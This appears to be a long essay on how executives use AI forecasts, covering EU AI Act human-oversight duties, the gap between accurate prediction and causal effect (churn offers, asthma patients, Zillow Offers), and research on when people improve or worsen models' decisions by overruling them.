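The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

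The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and interpret its output correctly. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that they must be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules. A grace period may delay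 the duties further for some systems.

Most strategic forecasts probably fall outside Article 14. Models that estimate whether a company will succeed in a new market or how much an acquisition is worth don't belong to any of the listed fields. Executives are more likely to encounter the Act when they approve a system that affects individuals, such as software for screening job applicants, ranking staff for redundancy or deciding who can borrow.

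Even there, Article 14 covers only part of the problem Hill describes. Suppose a personnel officer oversees software that ranks staff for redundancy. She knows it underrates part-time workers, and she corrects the individual cases she sees. The board then receives a plan that relies on the software's estimates for the whole workforce and doesn't mention part-time workers. The officer may have done everything Article 14 envisages, but the directors would still be approving a plan they don't understand.

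*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on AI providers and so neglecting other causes of overreliance, including the context in which people work. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give the personnel officer fewer cases or a manager who listens to her. The paper also predicts that a duty to make people aware of a bias will be hard to enforce, since awareness is hard to prove.

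### Rubber stamps and crumple zones

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. If people can't reliably catch a system's mistakes, an official who signs off its outputs adds little protection, but her presence helps the organisation defend using it. Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight, in which an institution must justify and evaluate the system before the public or its representatives review and approve it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies his ideas to the Act.

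*Trust in AI* (2022), from the London think tank RUSI, similarly argues that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate response to concerns about military AI, because the technology is spreading so widely and advancing so fast.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it requires more than a signature, since the overseer must be able to understand, overrule and stop the system. Removing that duty would not fix a flawed system, and might leave nobody able to switch it off. Institutional oversight could also become a formality. Hill warns that executives may use governance routines to legitimise a decision they have already made, and an agency determined to buy a system might write a persuasive justification for it. The two approaches are compatible. A company could require its managers to show that a system is suitable before buying it, and still give somebody the power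 to stop it afterwards.

Green's criticism also applies to Hill's own fourth task if an organisation carries it out badly. The directors in the market-entry example had formal authority, a written paper and an opportunity to vote no, but they had no reason to ask about the supplier. Hill therefore predicts that giving approvers better access to the grounds, while keeping their power to intervene, will improve accountability more than adding another approval.

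Hill also draws on Madeleine Elish, who introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a related injustice, in which a visible human takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though others had more control over what happened. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. If the market entry fails, the company might blame the strategy manager whose name is on the briefing, although she didn't choose the summarising software and had only a day to compare five markets.

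This description fits executives less well than machine operators. Executives usually have the authority to ask for more analysis, postpone a decision or refuse to use a system, and they keep the obligations of their position when they delegate a task to AI. They are also well placed to shift blame onto someone who had little control over the outcome. Still, a minister who has to respond within an hour to an assessment from a system she can't question may have much less control than her title suggests.

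Hill would divide responsibility according to influence and control. The people who commissioned the system, maintained its data, approved its use and acted on its output would each have to explain their own part. An executive would need an adequate account of the main assumptions, the unresolved problems and who could intervene, but she wouldn't need to reconstruct the model's calculations. For the market entry, the company could keep the successive documents and record who changed what. If the directors had asked what the 70% depended on and received a false answer, whoever gave it would bear most of the responsibility. If nobody had asked, the directors would have to explain why they risked $40m without finding out.

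## Whether an accurate prediction tells an executive what to do

An accurate forecast can be enough for one decision and almost useless for another. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains why with two imaginary policymakers. One sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The other faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first only needs to know how likely rain is, but the second needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

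They also give a formula. If *X*₀ is the action, *Y* the outcome and π the payoff, a small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/d*X*₀ = ∂π/∂*X*₀ + (∂π/∂*Y*) × (∂*Y*/∂*X*₀)

The term ∂π/∂*X*₀ is the value of the action if the outcome stays the same. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so estimating this term requires predicting *Y*. The factor ∂*Y*/∂*X*₀ is how much the action changes the outcome, and estimating it requires knowledge of cause and effect. This factor is zero for umbrellas, which don't affect the weather, but rarely zero for executives, who mostly spend money on things like price cuts and new factories because they want to change an outcome.

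### When a forecast is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. The operation relieves pain for the rest of a patient's life but takes months to recover from, so it is futile for patients who die soon afterwards. Doctors already know that it helps people who live long enough, and only need to predict who will. The researchers trained a model on the insurance claims of about 65,000 patients and tested it on another 33,000. They ignored deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused some of them. Over the next 11 months, about 4% of all patients died, compared with 24% of those the model ranked in the riskiest tenth.

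The researchers estimate that giving those operations to typical eligible patients instead would have let Medicare avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and redirect $158m. But it would also have delayed surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived. Somebody still has to judge whether sparing one patient a futile operation is worth delaying more than three useful ones.

Bail decisions are similar. A defendant in jail can't commit a crime on the street, so the judge knows roughly what detention does and mainly needs to predict what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues say in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that how much an algorithm can reduce crime or jailing depends on being clear about how predictions lead to decisions, which payoffs count, and what would have happened if the judge had decided differently.

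Supporters of letting the model decide can also cite Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024), which calculates the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. The researchers found large benefits at no net cost to the government in all four fields. They see this as a reason to develop and carefully evaluate more algorithms, not necessarily to expand the ones they studied.

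### Which customers to make an offer to

Suppose a phone company wants to stop customers from leaving. Its model correctly predicts that 60% of the customers in group A will leave this year, and 30% of those in group B. The obvious plan is to send group A a retention offer. But the model predicts what will happen without an offer, and the company needs to know what an offer would change. Suppose each offer costs $20, each customer kept is worth $500, and the offers would have these effects:

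| Group | Leave without an offer | Leave with an offer | Customers kept per 1,000 offers | Net gain per 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 20 | −$10,000 |
| B | 30% | 18% | 120 | +$40,000 |

The company would lose money by following the model's ranking, and a better forecast wouldn't help because the forecasts are already right. Perhaps many people in group A are moving abroad, while those in group B are only annoyed about their bills. Marketers call the change an offer produces its "lift". The company needs a lift of 4 percentage points to break even, since $20 is 4% of $500.

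Ranking customers by risk would work if lift rose with risk. If the offer persuaded a fifth of the likely leavers in either group to stay, 1,000 offers would keep 120 customers if sent to group A and 60 if sent to group B, so the riskier group would be the right one to target. An executive who works down a list of the riskiest customers, suppliers or projects is therefore assuming that they are the ones she can do most to help.

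Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used field experiments to question whether companies should target the customers most likely to leave. The American Marketing Association (2019) summarises her work, which used data from a wireless company, as showing that lift, or how much a retention effort changes a customer's behaviour, is a better guide than risk to which customers to target. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a model that ranks customers by how much an offer would change their behaviour and the company's cash flow, net of the offer's cost. In two field experiments, retention campaigns that used this model were significantly more profitable than those that used competing models.

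A model still selected the customers in those campaigns, so the results are not evidence against letting a model decide, as long as it predicts the effect of the action.

### Several possible remedies

The phone company had only one action to consider. When there are several possible actions, even a perfect forecast may not show which one to take. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a mathematical model in which hidden conditions determine an outcome and each action can fix one condition. One of its examples is a college that wants more first-year students to return for a second year.

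Suppose a student returns only if she has enough money and understands enough calculus. Of 1,600 students, a quarter lack the money and a quarter lack the calculus, independently of each other, so 900 have both, 300 lack only money, 300 lack only calculus, and 100 lack both. The college can give each student either financial aid or tutoring, for $5,000 per student, and it values each returning student at $10,000.

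A perfect forecast would identify all 700 students who are going to leave, but not their reasons. If the college tutored them all, only the 300 who lacked calculus alone would return, and it would gain

300 × $10,000 − 700 × $5,000 = −$0.5m.

Giving all of them financial aid would have the same result. A calculus test predicts departures less well, because it misses the 300 students who lack only money. But if the college tutored the 400 who failed the test, it would gain

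300 × $10,000 − 400 × $5,000 = +$1m.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best one for improving it, except where a single action is decisive. They assume that the planner already knows how conditions produce the outcome, but executives often don't know this. Still, a chief executive who hears that a subsidiary will probably miss its targets would usually do better to find out whether the problem is its prices, staff or products than to pay for a more precise forecast.

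### The low-risk asthma patients

A forecast can also depend on past decisions that the executive is about to reverse. In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), one system learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

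In one of the project's datasets, about 11% of patients died. Suppose the death rate for asthma patients was 5% with intensive care and would have been 25% at home. A model trained on these data would correctly predict a 5% risk for them. If a hospital then sent them home because of that prediction, they would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low, and five times as many would die. Testing the model on cases held back from training wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those cases had received intensive care too.

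The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which were hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one dataset the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew how to correct a neural network's predictions for patients with asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had got wrong. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors treated them aggressively.

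Caruana and colleagues later trained an interpretable model on one of the datasets. It predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect the latter two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care. Because the model adds up a separate score for each factor, a doctor can find a misleading score and remove or reverse it.

Whether the model needs correcting depends on how people use it. In a talk, Caruana (2022) says the original model is right for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer that only wants to forecast deaths won't change anyone's care, so asthma patients will still go to intensive care and most will survive.

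Companies can make the same mistake. If a firm's best managers look after its largest accounts, a model may rate those accounts as very unlikely to leave. A director looking for savings might conclude that the accounts need less attention. Before acting on a low risk score, she should ask what the firm was doing for those customers when it collected the data, and whether her decision would stop that work.

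### Predictions that change what they predict

A model's accuracy can rise even when a company does harm by acting on its forecasts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

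Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. When the hospital treats everyone, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours would still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing ones would. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths within six months. Yet the model now distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better, because the survival gap between the groups has doubled. Its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, counting ties as half. If the hospital monitored only AUC, it would think the policy was a success.

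A good decision can also make a model look less accurate. For example, a bank's model may predict that a borrower will default, and the bank may prevent the default by giving the borrower more time to repay. The forecast then counts as a mistake even though it was useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital could withdraw a beneficial model for this reason.

They also prove that a model is useless for choosing treatments if its probabilities are accurate both before and after a hospital starts using it, because either the treatments haven't changed or they have changed only for patients on whom they have no effect. The proof assumes a simple setting in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the paper tests its results on simulated data, not data from real hospitals. But an executive who introduces a model to prevent bad outcomes should probably worry if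 those outcomes keep happening exactly as often as the model predicts.

Sometimes nobody can find out whether a prediction was right, as with a loan that a manager refuses. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. The patients die, so the doctors never learn whether any of them would have recovered. A retailer might also stop refurbishing a shop because a model predicts that it will fail. If the shop then fails, the model's record improves, even if the lack of refurbishment may have caused the failure. This is a problem for the view that a model should decide wherever its record is better, since that record may partly reflect decisions people made because of its predictions.

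A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *Performative paternalism* discusses the models that governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic to estimate needs such as critical care beds. A frightening forecast can lead a government to impose restrictions and the public to keep their distance, so that hospitals need fewer beds. A minister therefore can't judge the model just by whether the beds ran out. She needs to know how many beds it predicted hospitals would need under the restrictions and public behaviour that followed.

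### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, renovated and resold homes. On an earnings call on 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) explained why it was closing the business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the aim had been to make a market in homes without taking much risk on prices. To do this, Zillow had to forecast what homes would be worth three to six months ahead. It aimed to keep its average result on homes sold within 2 percentage points of breaking even.

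Zillow missed this target in both directions. It made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Its chief financial officer, Allen Parker, said the company had decided to buy homes faster after a good first quarter, while its forecasts weren't keeping up with rapidly rising prices. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half of the year, and Zillow found that it had agreed to pay more for many homes than it could sell them for.

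By then Zillow owned many homes, having bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). According to Zillow Group's statement of the same day, it wrote down the value of its homes by about $304m that quarter and expected another $240m to $265m of losses in the next. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. On the call, Parker estimated that closing the business would cost a further $175m to $230m.

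Barton mainly blamed the forecasts. Inman (2021) quotes him as saying that Zillow had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to make the business safe. But Zillow had a warning in the second quarter, when its profit was almost three times its own tolerance. That was also a forecasting error, and although it was in Zillow's favor, it was a reason to slow down until the forecasts improved.

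Operational problems also contributed. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that when Zillow first paused buying homes in October, it cited a renovation backlog and limited capacity. Barton said on the call that such delays meant holding homes longer, which exposed the company to more price changes.

Zillow's way of using the forecasts may also have affected which homes it bought. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted one. Suppose half of its offers were 5% too high and half were 5% too low, so that they were right on average. If 15% of sellers accepted the high offers and 5% accepted the low ones, three-quarters of the homes Zillow bought would be ones it had overpaid for. Its average overpayment would be

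0.75 × 5% − 0.25 × 5% = 2.5%,

which is already more than its tolerance. These acceptance rates are invented, and Zillow's executives attributed the losses to volatile prices. But anyone who makes offers that sellers can refuse should expect to win more of the ones that are too high.

Barton thought Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets but would need to become much larger to make consistent profits. National Mortgage Professional reports that the company planned to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8bn. A 6% loss on those homes would be $168m. The same percentage loss on ten times as many homes would be about $1.7bn, more than half of the $3.2bn Zillow had in cash and investments.

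The forecasts were therefore a cause of the failure, but executives had relied on them to decide how many homes to buy. Unlike the treatment of the asthma patients, buying a single house has little effect on the outcome being predicted, in this case its later sale price. Each purchase was therefore more like taking an umbrella because rain is forecast than paying for a rain dance to bring rain. Causal knowledge could have helped Zillow's executives mainly to judge what would make the forecasts fail, such as a sudden slowdown in price rises, and how many homes the company could afford to own if that happened.

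### When to run a trial or a pilot

An executive can start by asking whether her decision will change the outcome the model predicts. If it won't, as when an insurer sets aside money for storm damage, she needs only an accurate forecast and a judgement about payoffs. If she wants to change the outcome, as with a retention offer or a reorganisation, she also needs to know what effect her action will have.

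The market entry with a 70% chance of success belongs in the second group, because there is no outcome to predict unless the company enters. The model learned from companies that had chosen to enter. If most of them entered only after finding a strong local partner, 70% may be far too high for a company that hasn't found one.

Executives aren't necessarily better than models at estimating effects. The phone company's marketing director might also have sent the offers to group A. The most reliable way to estimate an offer's effect is a randomised trial, in which the company chooses at random who gets the offer. With about 200 customers receiving an offer and 200 not, the company would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point effect in group B. For the same chance of detecting the 2-point effect in group A, it would need about 9,500 customers in each half. A large phone company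 could run a trial of that size, but a manufacturer with 300 corporate clients couldn't.

A trial can also test whether using a model improves outcomes. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of care-givers access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients. A company could similarly give a forecasting tool to half of its regional managers, chosen at random, and compare their results with the other half's. This would test the combined effect of the forecasts and how managers use them. Comparing results before and after everyone gets the tool is less reliable, because the market or other company policies may also have changed.

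A board can sometimes introduce a new pricing policy to its regions in a random order. Before entering a new market, it can run a pilot in one city to see whether its cost estimates are realistic and whether customers turn up. The pilot wouldn't show whether the results came from a good plan or local luck, especially if managers picked the most promising city. Rivals might also ignore a small pilot and then cut their prices when the company enters the whole country.

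Conditions during a pilot may also be unusually favorable. Zillow Offers was still small by its own standards after three and a half years, and its profit in the second quarter of 2021 came during an exceptional rise in home prices. Before starting a pilot, executives should write down what result would make them stop and which conditions the pilot won't test. For those conditions, they have to rely on their own account of what causes success, as the theory-based view of strategy recommends. They would be prudent to limit how much they commit until they have seen the business perform in a bad year.

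## Whether a human final say improves on the model

Even when a decision needs only an accurate forecast, a company has to choose whether anyone may overrule the model. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, an executive could improve on a more accurate model only if more than half of her overrides were right. Laboratory experiments and studies of real recruiters and judges give some idea of how often people do this.

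### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI performed. The 370 resulting effects were put on a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

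| People with AI, compared with | Effects | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, in decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
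| The same, in creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people in the experiments, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so these results are mostly evidence about a human final say.

Results varied widely around the average. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination still did better than both people and AI alone in 44% of cases. The combination did significantly better on creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended such as a text, than on decision tasks, although its gain on creation tasks could be due to chance.

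Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. This is a problem for those who think AI should advise, because they count on such information to help people spot a model's mistakes. Experts gained no more than other participants. The figure for augmentation may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of a bias towards publishing studies in which AI helped people, though they found no such signs for synergy.

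### Hotel reviews and birds

How well the combination did depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

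If people had switched to the AI's answer in a random share *r* of their disagreements about hotel reviews, they would have scored 55 + 18*r* percent. This equals their actual score of 69% when *r* is about 0.78, so they did no better than they could have by switching at random. With the birds, random switching would have given 81 − 8*r* percent, which is never more than 81%. To reach 90%, people must have been good at telling when the AI was right and they were wrong.

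Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, a human final say is most likely to worsen a model's results on tasks where the model outperforms the company's staff. Those are probably also the tasks for which companies most want to buy a model.

A company can also use what its staff know without letting them overrule the model on everything. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images on which its estimated accuracy was higher than a person's, and passed the rest to people. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance like this, and in one of them the combination did worse than people alone, so the method is promising but unproven.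 Berger and colleagues add that combining independent human and AI judgements statistically is well documented to produce better results than either alone. For example, a manager could estimate a licence date independently, and a formula could average her estimate with the model's.

### Experiments in which nobody learns the answer

People can't easily learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. In August 2026, Berger and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

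Synergy was *g* = 0.12 in studies with feedback and −0.17 in those without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, *g* was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, *g* was 0.30, but this estimate was based on only 24 effects, and its interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

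A plausible reason for this pattern is that people who learn the right answer after reading the AI's reasons can find out which kinds of reasons tend to accompany mistakes. Without the right answer, reading the reasons may just make people more convinced that the AI is correct.

But the result is correlational. None of the 74 studies compared participants who received feedback with otherwise similar participants who didn't, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for each of the other factors in the original meta-analysis, but settling the question would take an experiment that varied feedback. Such an experiment might find a larger benefit, because most of the existing studies report only average performance over the whole session, including the first cases, before participants had a chance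 to learn.

### Experiments with no way to find the right answer

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers shouldn't call people's decisions biased unless a perfectly rational person with the same information could have worked out the best choice. That person would need to know how the researchers will score the decisions, and enough about the cases and the AI to calculate how likely each outcome is.

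They imagine a study in which people use a model that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. In a simplified version, participants know that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. Suppose 5% are late, and the model correctly predicts 80% of the late flights and 80% of the punctual ones. Out of 1,000 flights, it will flag 40 of the 50 late ones and 190 of the 950 punctual ones, so only 40 of its 230 warnings, or 17%, will be right. If half of all flights were late, 80% of its warnings would be right.

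If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a participant should ignore a warning in the first situation and follow it in the second. But she can't tell which situation she is in, because the researchers haven't told her. Researchers who then accuse her of overreliance are blaming her for lacking that information.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, and their standard applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Another 25 did not, and four didn't report enough detail to tell. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also judged participants by a different scoring rule from the one they used to pay them.

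This objection weakens the usual explanations of the meta-analysis's results more than the results themselves. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed experiment can show whether people were more accurate with AI than without it, even if it can't show that they were biased. The average of −0.23 can therefore still describe how the combinations performed. But people may have performed badly partly because researchers withheld what they needed, and not because they were stubborn or gullible.

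This shouldn't reassure executives much, because they are often in the same position as the participants. If a vendor says its fraud model is 80% accurate but doesn't say how common fraud is, a customer can't tell how many of the model's warnings will be right.

### Recruiters who overrule a hiring test

Managers know their jobs and face real consequences, so they might use overrides better than participants in a laboratory. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and recruiters could overrule the rating. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first few weeks in paid training.

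The researchers counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired an applicant while a better-rated one was not hired. They compared 445 recruiters, adjusting for differences in their locations and applicants. Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Introducing the test lengthened employment by about 26% in locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher. Recruiters therefore did better with the test than without it, but they would probably have done better still if they had overruled it less.

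Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour from six of the firms and found no evidence that the people recruiters hired as exceptions made up for leaving sooner by working faster. The better-rated applicants whom recruiters passed over also don't seem to have been unusually weak that month. Some of them got jobs at the same firm later, and the green and yellow applicants in this group stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The green applicants also stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, although that difference could be chance.

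The study wasn't an experiment. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made exceptions. The results don't show that every override was a mistake, but they fit Grove and Meehl's advice that experts should overrule a formula only occasionally.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

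In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) assessed individual decision makers using data on 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant. Judges overruled it in 18% of all cases and in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention.

A strict judge will see less misconduct among the people she releases even if she is no better at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm's results if it had released the same share of defendants. A lender could test its managers in the same way. Suppose a manager approves 70% of applicants, and 4.5% of them default. The model would approve 80%, and 5% of them would default, but if it approved only 70%, its default rate would be 4%. The manager's default rate is lower than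 the model's only because she approves fewer applicants, and she is worse at picking borrowers.

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the defendants a strict judge detained resembled some of those a lenient judge released. The researchers used this similarity to estimate the missing outcomes.

One study found that judges' overrides of an algorithm raised misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

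These judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information available to the algorithm similarly, and differed mainly in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence about the judges' reasoning as suggestive.

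The study gives some support to both sides. Some people do have useful information that a model lacks and know how to use it, as supporters of human choice argue. But most of the judges who could override the algorithm would have done better not to. Letting every judge override it increases misconduct, though a ban would lose the benefit of the best judges' decisions. An organisation could give the power only to people who have shown that they use it well, but it would need a lot of data to identify them. This study had about 600 cases per judge on average.

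People may also follow or overrule a model to protect themselves. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, even though the predictions hadn't changed, as *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) points out. This is consistent with recommendations changing how risky a decision is for the judge personally, perhaps because a judge who follows one can share the blame if things go wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A chief executive whose board is losing patience might behave similarly.

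### As models improve

As a model improves, fewer people will outperform it on their own, so more decisions will resemble the hotel reviews and fewer will resemble the birds. Suppose the AI's accuracy on hotel reviews rose from 73% to 85%, while people still scored 55% alone and still deferred to the AI in 78% of disagreements. With the AI's help, they would be right about 78% of the time, up from 69%, but they would trail the AI alone by almost 7 points, up from 4.

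Executives could easily miss that they are making the model's decisions worse. A director who compares her results with last year's will see that she has improved, but she won't see that the model would have done better alone unless somebody records what it would have decided. The meta-analysis shows a similar pattern. People gained more from AI when it was better than them (*g* = 0.74) than when it was worse (*g* = 0.40), even though a human final say did harm only in the first case.

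Later experiments look more favourable to a human final say. Synergy was −0.56 in experiments from 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. The last two figures aren't significantly different from zero, and Vaccaro and colleagues think the rise could be due to better-designed studies. All these experiments predate today's language models, which may be stronger than people at many more tasks. How much people can still add depends partly on whether they make different mistakes from the model, and Byun and Wilder found mixed results on this for GPT-5 models.

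As a model improves, the purpose of a human check may also change from raising average accuracy to catching rare but very serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues note that average accuracy ignores the cost of such errors. Suppose a manager reviews 1,000 of a model's decisions. She wrongly overturns 20 good ones, at a cost of $10,000 each, and stops one that would have cost $1m. Her review leaves 19 fewer correct decisions but saves the company $800,000. A company could reasonably keep her in that role, provided she does notice the expensive error.

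### What applies to executive decisions

Slow feedback weakens the case for letting executives overrule forecasts, because a director who chooses markets has little chance to learn when she should overrule a forecast. If she relies on a language model's memo, she gets explanations without feedback, the combination that had the worst results in the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues. Those experiments used short tasks with known answers, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to be wary of a persuasive memo.

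On the other hand, an executive may know much more that the model doesn't than the people in these studies did. The bail judges generally decided before the hearing, from a short report, and the hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. A chief executive may have spent months with the managers of a company she wants to buy. The experiments and the bail study could therefore underestimate what she can add. But extra contact doesn't guarantee good overrides. Recruiters can meet the people they hire, and those who overruled the test most often still did worse.

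The studies also had fixed goals. The law required the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could treat more misconduct at the same release rate as worse judgement. But executives often have to choose the goal. Suppose a model correctly predicts that closing a factory would save $5m a year, and the directors keep it open for the sake of the town. They have given up the savings, but they haven't made a forecasting error. Evidence that people are bad at overruling forecasts is therefore not a reason to let a model decide how much weight to give the town's interests.

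Directors who dislike a forecast could disguise their objection as a defense of a value. A company could deal with this by making directors say, before they vote, whether they dispute the forecast or the goal. If they dispute the goal, they can change how much each outcome is worth and repeat the calculation. If they dispute the forecast, they should need a clear "broken leg" to overrule it, meaning a decisive fact that the model didn't take into account.

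Most of the experiments also gave people a fixed set of options, whereas executives can add new ones. Using AI to draft alternatives is closer to a creation task, where the results were better but uncertain. The experiments don't show how good the resulting strategies would be.

A company can run its own tests on decisions it makes often. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports Vaccaro's view that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and suggests randomised experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. A retailer could test demand forecasts this way by randomly assigning products to the three methods.

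It couldn't do the same with an acquisition, so it would have to choose a default. If the model has a good record on similar cases, the evidence favours requiring anyone who wants to overrule it to justify doing so. If the model has no record, the evidence doesn't favour either default, because the experiments in the meta-analysis all used AI whose accuracy the researchers could measure.

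## Whether executives notice when the output is wrong

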